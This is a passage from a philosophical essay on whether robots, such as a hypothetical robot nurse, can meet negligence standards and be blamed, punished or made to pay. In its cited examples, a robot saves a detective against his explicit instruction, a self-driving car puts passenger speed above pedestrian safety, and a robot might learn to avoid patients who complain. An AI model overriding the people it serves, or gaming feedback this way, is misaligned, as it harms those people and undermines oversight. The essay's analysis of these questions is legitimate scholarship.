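The main cases concern paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good. A seriously ill man decides, after careful thought, to end his life, and either a robot or a passer-by named Rachel stops him. Ho assumes that both interventions are justified but finds the robot's worse. Rachel acts because she cares about him, and if he resents her, she might apologise or explain. Resenting the robot achieves nothing because it has no will, good or bad.

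A scene from the film *I, Robot* illustrates a similar point. A robot can rescue only one of two people from drowning. It saves a detective, who has a 45% chance of survival, rather than a girl with an 11% chance, although he tells it to save her. The detective distrusts robots afterwards. Ho thinks his distrust could be reasonable even though the robot did nothing impermissible, because his life depended on something he can neither blame nor forgive.

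The inference from Rachel's care to an additional justification for interfering is doubtful. Her care may make the interference easier to forgive without making it more justified, as a burglar's apology does for a burglary. A man who has firmly decided something for himself might find being overruled by a caring stranger no better than being overruled by a machine. Ho also accepts that the human-relative reason can be outweighed, for instance when a robot is better at the task or the task is dangerous, but doesn't explain how to judge its weight.

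The argument still has some force where care conflicts with a patient's wishes. It fits the finding that people accepted forced medication when a human decided on it but not when a machine did. If Ho is right, the circumstances a court considers might have to include whether a human or a robot acted. When a patient tries to leave her bed against advice, a human nurse may be right to hold her arm briefly while trying to persuade her, but a robot might have to limit itself to persuading her and calling someone. Most of the precautions negligence law requires, such as reading a chart or calling a doctor, do not override anybody's wishes, so the robot and the nurse have the same reasons to take them.

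### Which parts of the test a robot could satisfy

The table applies each position to a robot that feels nothing. Its first question covers what the reasonable-person test examines, and the other two, about motives and agency, usually fall outside the test. Few of the authors discuss negligence, so some entries are inferences from what they say about agency.

| Position | Could it foresee harm and take the precaution? | Could it act because the patient's pain is a reason? | Could it be a moral agent? |
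|---|---|---|---|
| Himma | Yes | No, because knowing right from wrong presupposes consciousness | No |
| Johnson | Yes | No, because its purposes belong to other people | No |
| Floridi and Sanders | Yes | Their definition does not require it | Yes, if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable |
| DeBaets | Yes | Yes, if it recognises her needs and aims at her good | Yes |
| Coeckelbergh | Yes | It could appear to, which is enough in practice | Only "virtually" |
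| Véliz | In some tasks | No, because nothing matters to it | No |
| Purves, Jenkins and Strawser | Where rules can capture what is needed | No | No |
| Semler | Yes, in principle | Yes, in principle | Yes, in principle |
| Howells-Whitaker and Lazar | Yes, in principle | Yes, if the commitment is robust | Yes, and a person too if it has an idea of its own good |
| Ho | Yes, but it may have less reason than a human to override her wishes | It lacks the reasons that come from human relationships | Only in the behaviourist sense |

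On almost every position, a robot can meet the standard of conduct, at least in familiar situations. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser are the main exception, because reasonable care often requires judgment that they think no rule can capture. But their argument depends on an outdated view of how programmers make machines behave.

Whether the robot could act for the right considerations depends on what acting for a consideration involves. If it means that the patient's pain changes the robot's plan in the right way across many different cases, and explains why the robot forms that plan, then a robot could do it without feeling anything. Himma and Véliz would still deny that such a robot was a moral agent, so on their view of agency it would have moral competence without moral agency. Semler would say that a robot with this ability and the other three capacities had become a moral agent. If acting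 for a consideration means caring about the patient in a way that involves feeling, only a sentient robot could do it, and the robot would have to do far more than the law requires of a nurse.

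## What it means to hold a robot to a standard

People will have to decide what to do when a robot fails, whether or not it can act for moral reasons. When a human nurse falls short of reasonable care, people can demand an explanation from her, blame her, punish her or require her to pay compensation. She may face all four responses, but each depends on a different assumption about her.

| Response | What it presupposes in its target | Could a robot supply it? |
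|---|---|---|
| Demanding an account | It can explain what it did and understand the challenge | Partly, if its explanations are accurate |
| Blaming | It was at fault and, on many views, can feel guilt and make amends | Disputed |
| Punishing | Something can be bad for it | Probably not, if it feels nothing |
| Requiring compensation | It has money | Yes, if the law lets it own any |

Robots can account for their actions to different degrees. In *The point of blaming AI systems*, Altehenger and Menges doubt that anyone can yet have a real conversation with an AI system about the wrong it did, because even its designers often cannot tell why it reached a conclusion. They mention an "ethical black box", a device like a flight recorder that would store the steps of each decision. This would help the patient's family find out what happened, but it would not make the robot answerable, just as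 a flight recorder does not make an aeroplane answerable.

### Resentment and the moral community

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson argued that holding people responsible consists in attitudes such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness. If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt equally whether he slipped or did it out of contempt, but you resent only the contempt. You feel resentment when someone shows you ill will or indifference, indignation when they show it to somebody else, and guilt when you show it yourself. Having these attitudes towards people means treating them as members of a moral community, who owe others some goodwill and can expect it in return.

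Strawson describes two ways resentment can be misplaced. The person may have an excuse, such as having been pushed, or may be someone to whom the usual demands do not apply, at least for now. The Open University's guide to the essay gives a child and an addict as examples of the second. We take what Strawson calls the objective attitude towards such people. We try to manage, treat or train them, and although we can talk to them, we don't really quarrel with them.

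Nearly everything a hospital would do with a faulty robot nurse fits the objective attitude. It would monitor the robot, update it or take it off the ward. Resentment would make sense only if the robot's failure expressed a lack of regard for the patient, which negligence law does not require.

### Is reliable conduct enough?

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, starts from Strawson's view and reaches a surprising conclusion about robots:

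1. A morally responsible agent is a fitting target of our practices of praise and blame.
2. These practices respond to behaviour, because people cannot observe one another's reasons. They also shape behaviour, through the sting of blame and the pleasure of praise.
3. So the capacity they require is the capacity to follow moral norms reliably.
4. A robot could have that capacity.
5. Such a robot would be a morally responsible agent and, if responsibility is all that membership requires, a member of the moral community.

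To support the second step, Gogoshin points out that we often praise people who help only to impress bystanders. Parents teach children to behave well long before the children can understand why they should, and Gogoshin compares this conditioning to programming. Humans need to feel approval and disapproval to learn, but a robot could comply by design. Gogoshin leaves engineers to find out whether they can build such a robot.

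The third step does not follow. We can see only what people do, but we may still be responding to what we think it reveals about their motives, just as a doctor who can observe only a patient's symptoms is still treating the disease. Gogoshin replies that we usually ask about motives only after someone has done wrong, but that is when we need to know whether to blame them.

Gogoshin holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity for responsibility, even though people treat them as having it. This also has the awkward consequence that a nurse who skipped the second check on morphine once would be responsible, while one who had skipped it for years might not be. Most people would judge the second nurse more harshly. The least reliable robots would likewise escape responsibility.

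Gogoshin concedes that anyone who objects to counting robots as members of the community could add a further condition, such as sentience. A robot also can't feel guilt, so people may find no satisfaction in blaming it and have nobody to forgive. Gogoshin replies that someone can be responsible even when it would be inappropriate to actively blame them. For cases where the wrongdoer cannot make amends, Gogoshin proposes "alternative accountability structures", institutions that would make amends on its behalf. After a patient's death, such an institution could meet the family and arrange compensation. This is a good proposal, but it would work equally well if the robot were not responsible for anything.

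### Blaming the robot and missing the culprit

Babushkina (2020) argues in *Robots to Blame?* that blaming robots is both irrational and morally wrong. It is irrational because robots do not meet the conditions that make blame and resentment appropriate. Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, quote her as saying that robots have "quasi-responsibilities at best, and they do not free humans from blame". A hospital can assign a robot to check a patient's breathing every hour, but its staff still have a duty to make sure the checks happen. If the family blames the robot for a missed check, Babushkina would call this scapegoating, because it directs their anger away from whoever was at fault.

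The danger is real, since Meier and colleagues found that people who blamed a machine more blamed the human involved less. But blame can also move from one human to another. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) found that when a machine was "completely autonomous" rather than supervised, participants held its supervisor less responsible and other parties, such as the manufacturer, more responsible. If a robot nurse were badly designed, shifting blame from its supervisor to its manufacturer would be an improvement.

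Stedtler and Leventi accept the point about scapegoating and add that social expectations affect which humans get the blame. If a robot needs help in front of a man and a woman, Stedtler and Leventi expect people to blame the woman if she doesn't help and to praise the man if he does. They cite a study in which men interrupted voice assistants more often than women did and preferred an apologetic assistant with a female voice to one with a male voice. Other work suggests that people carry habits from dealing with robots over to dealing with humans. None of this directly shows that a robot's errors lead people to blame women unfairly, and Stedtler and Leventi call for research on this. A hospital should still watch for it, because people could easily blame a nurse for missing a robot's mistake when nobody had given her time to supervise the robot.

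They also criticise Strawson for assuming that people meet as equals. Someone with little power may get no apology when a more powerful person treads on her foot, and others may blame her for complaining. They think blaming robots does threaten our moral practices, but also reveals faults those practices already had.

Altehenger and Menges defend blaming AI systems, arguing that blame does several useful things even if its target understands nothing. Their main example is a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over the safety of pedestrians. By blaming the car, people can protest against its priorities, show others what they value and start a discussion about how cars should drive. People similarly condemn long-dead slaveholders, who cannot reply.

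The comparison is weaker than it looks because the slaveholders, unlike the car, were at fault. A pedestrian could achieve just as much by protesting against the company that set the car's priorities, and the company could change them. Altehenger and Menges accept that blaming a machine may let the real culprit off, so they claim only that we have some reason to blame it, which other reasons can outweigh. Their case is stronger when the culprit is absent and a victim needs support immediately. If a robot waiter serves white customers first, for example, a diner who tells it off shows the other diners that he supports the customers it kept waiting.

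They also argue that a common objection to blaming the innocent does not apply to robots. Blaming an innocent person is unfair partly because it hurts her. If a robot cannot be hurt, blaming it is not unfair to the robot, and the remaining question is how the blame affects people.

### The responsibility gap

Sometimes there may be no human culprit to find. With an ordinary machine, we usually hold the operator responsible if it worked as the manual describes, and the manufacturer if it did not. In 2004, Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn fit neither case:

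1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict its behaviour.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, in principle, predict what it will do.
3. So they are not responsible for what it does.

Matthias thought society would have to accept a responsibility gap or give up such machines, and he considered giving them up unrealistic. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a related argument about weapons that choose their own targets. If such a weapon committed a war crime, he argued, the programmer and the commanding officer would not be responsible, because they did not control its choice. He thought the weapon could not be responsible either, because nobody could punish something that cannot suffer.

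One reply, which Lima and colleagues attribute to Henrik Sætra, is that people are responsible for choosing to use a machine they can't control. They also cite Deborah Johnson, who argues that a responsibility gap will arise only if designers choose to allow one, and that designers should take responsibility in advance. The legal idea of foreseeability supports this reply, since a manufacturer can predict that a robot will misread some charts even if it can't predict which ones.

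This reply doesn't cover every case. Suppose the manufacturer tested the robot thoroughly and the hospital supervised it properly, but it still ignored a patient gasping for breath. No competent nurse would have done that, so the robot's conduct fell below the reasonable-person standard, yet every person involved may have met it. Nobody is to blame when a human nurse makes a reasonable mistake, but here nobody is to blame even though the robot's conduct was unreasonable. Strict liability could compensate the family, but they would still have no one to resent.

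Others reply that several people are usually responsible for such harms. A developer, a hospital manager and a supervisor may each have contributed, and the difficulty is dividing responsibility among them. That is probably true of most accidents with robots, and it is a good reason to investigate before concluding that no one is responsible.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which is the duty to prevent harm. A remedy for one may do nothing about the others. If the hospital appoints someone to explain the robot's decisions to families, they can question her, even though she may not be to blame. In *From coder to creator*, Matthias (2009) suggests that a concept of "quasi-responsibility" might handle the responsibility gap. Babushkina's warning applies here, because a label that helps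 lawyers process a claim could also make it easier to overlook the people involved.

### Can blame teach a robot?

Malle and Scheutz call blame "pedagogical", so for them the point of blaming a robot depends on whether it can learn. They consider this ability more important for moral competence than free will in any metaphysical sense. Their view is closer to Strawson's than it may seem, since McGeer (2014) argues that Strawson's defence of responsibility is partly consequentialist, in that it depends partly on what our practices achieve.

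Gogoshin doubts that blame teaches adults much about morality. Someone who promised to help a friend move house, but stayed at a sports bar to watch the end of a match, already knew he should keep his promise. His friend's resentment gives him a different reason to keep promises, to avoid being resented. It may also give him a duty to apologise.

A robot that learned directly from people's anger could go badly wrong for the same reason. Suppose, in an invented example, that the robot nurse refuses 100 requests for morphine and is right 95 times. Patients complain about 60 of the correct refusals and all 5 of the mistaken ones. Only 5 of the 65 complaints, about 8%, are justified, so a robot that treated every complaint as a penalty would mostly learn to stop refusing. To learn when to refuse, it would have to work out whether each complaint was fair.

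Altehenger and Menges describe two ways a robot could use blame. It could pass complaints to a human supervisor, who would reprogram it where appropriate, or it could learn from them by itself after training on many examples of blame. A supervisor could discard the 60 unjustified complaints, but then only the supervisor would understand the criticism. Altehenger and Menges add that a robot that has learned its lesson will act on it, because it has no weakness of will. This is too optimistic, since a robot might learn the wrong lesson, such as to avoid patients who tend to complain.

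Blaming a robot for a failure means judging that it was at fault, while retraining it is a way to change its later behaviour. Either can happen without the other, as when a hospital sends a nurse on a course without blaming her. Retraining is clearly repair when engineers change the robot's software without presenting it with any reason to behave differently, just as they might replace a sensor.

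The case is less clear if someone explains to the robot why ignoring the gasping patient was wrong, and the robot then applies the explanation to patients with other symptoms. This resembles a nurse accepting criticism, and "repair" describes it poorly. Still, the explanation need not be blame, since a teacher can explain a mistake to a student without finding fault. Blame would also require the robot to be capable of fault, which the retraining does not establish.

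Retraining does not look like punishment either. If a thousand robots run on the same model and one makes a fatal error, the manufacturer will probably update all of them, and nobody would object that the other 999 had done nothing wrong.

### The wish to punish

Lima and colleagues surveyed 3,315 Americans about harm in medicine or war. Each participant read about an AI program, a robot or a human, either supervised or completely autonomous, and rated that agent on a four-point scale, shown as 0 to 3 in the table.

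| Average rating | AI programs and robots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness of what it did | 0.54 | 1.92 |

Participants thought that the machines were barely aware of what they had done, but still wanted to punish them to some extent. Those who judged a machine also rated what punishment would achieve on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, they doubted that it would deter the machine from future offences (−0.75) or satisfy the demand for retribution (−0.89). They were more hopeful that the machine could learn from its mistakes (0.55).

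Lima and colleagues conclude that people want to punish machines while believing that punishment would not work. The averages exaggerate this conflict because they combine people who disagree. Many participants wanted no punishment at all, and those who expected it to deter the machine tended to want more of it, though the correlation was modest (0.34). However, Lima and colleagues report that most participants wanted punishment regardless of these doubts. The survey did not ask whether punishing the humans would work, so people may have similar doubts about punishment in general.

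Lima and colleagues suggest that the wish to punish may be a wish to reform the machine, but in their own data, people who thought machines could learn wanted no more punishment than those who didn't (a correlation of −0.02). The philosopher John Danaher offers another explanation, the "retribution gap", in which people want a wrongdoer to suffer but a robot's wrongdoing may leave them with no suitable target. If a hospital switched the robot off in front of the family, it might give them some satisfaction, but it could also make them less likely to ask who had approved the robot.

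It is hard to see how punishment could be bad for a robot. Altehenger and Menges consider whether blame could harm an AI system by causing it pain, frustrating its desires, setting back its interests or making its life worse. They think current systems probably feel no pain, and they doubt the other possibilities. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that engineers should make military robots responsive to criticism and blame, and that punishing robots is not totally absurd. But if a robot changes its behaviour when someone explains what it did wrong, hurting it as well would need a further justification.

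Criminal law is another obstacle. *‘Hard AI Crime’* explains that culpability, or being at fault, justifies punishment on some theories and only limits it on others. On the second kind of theory, a court may punish offenders to deter others, but no more than they deserve. If a robot deserves no punishment, the court may not punish it, however useful that would be. One could object that the limit exists to protect people from undeserved harm, and that a robot which cannot be harmed needs no protection. But then switching it off is a safety measure, and there is no reason to call it punishment.

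### Making the robot pay

Compensation requires much less of a robot. The philosopher Christian List suggests backing an AI system's responsibility with assets, guarantees or insurance, so that the system or its legal representatives could pay for harm. A European Union proposal to give robots a form of legal personhood had a similar purpose, but AI and robotics experts signed an open letter against it. Participants in Lima and colleagues' survey also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96).

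Critics worry that a robot's legal status could shield people from liability they deserve. Suppose a manufacturer gives each robot nurse a fund of £100,000, and one of them causes £2 million of harm to a patient. If only the robot is liable, the patient's family is left £1.9 million short, even if the manufacturer was careless. The law could make the manufacturer pay the rest, but then the manufacturer's own insurance could do everything the robot's fund does.
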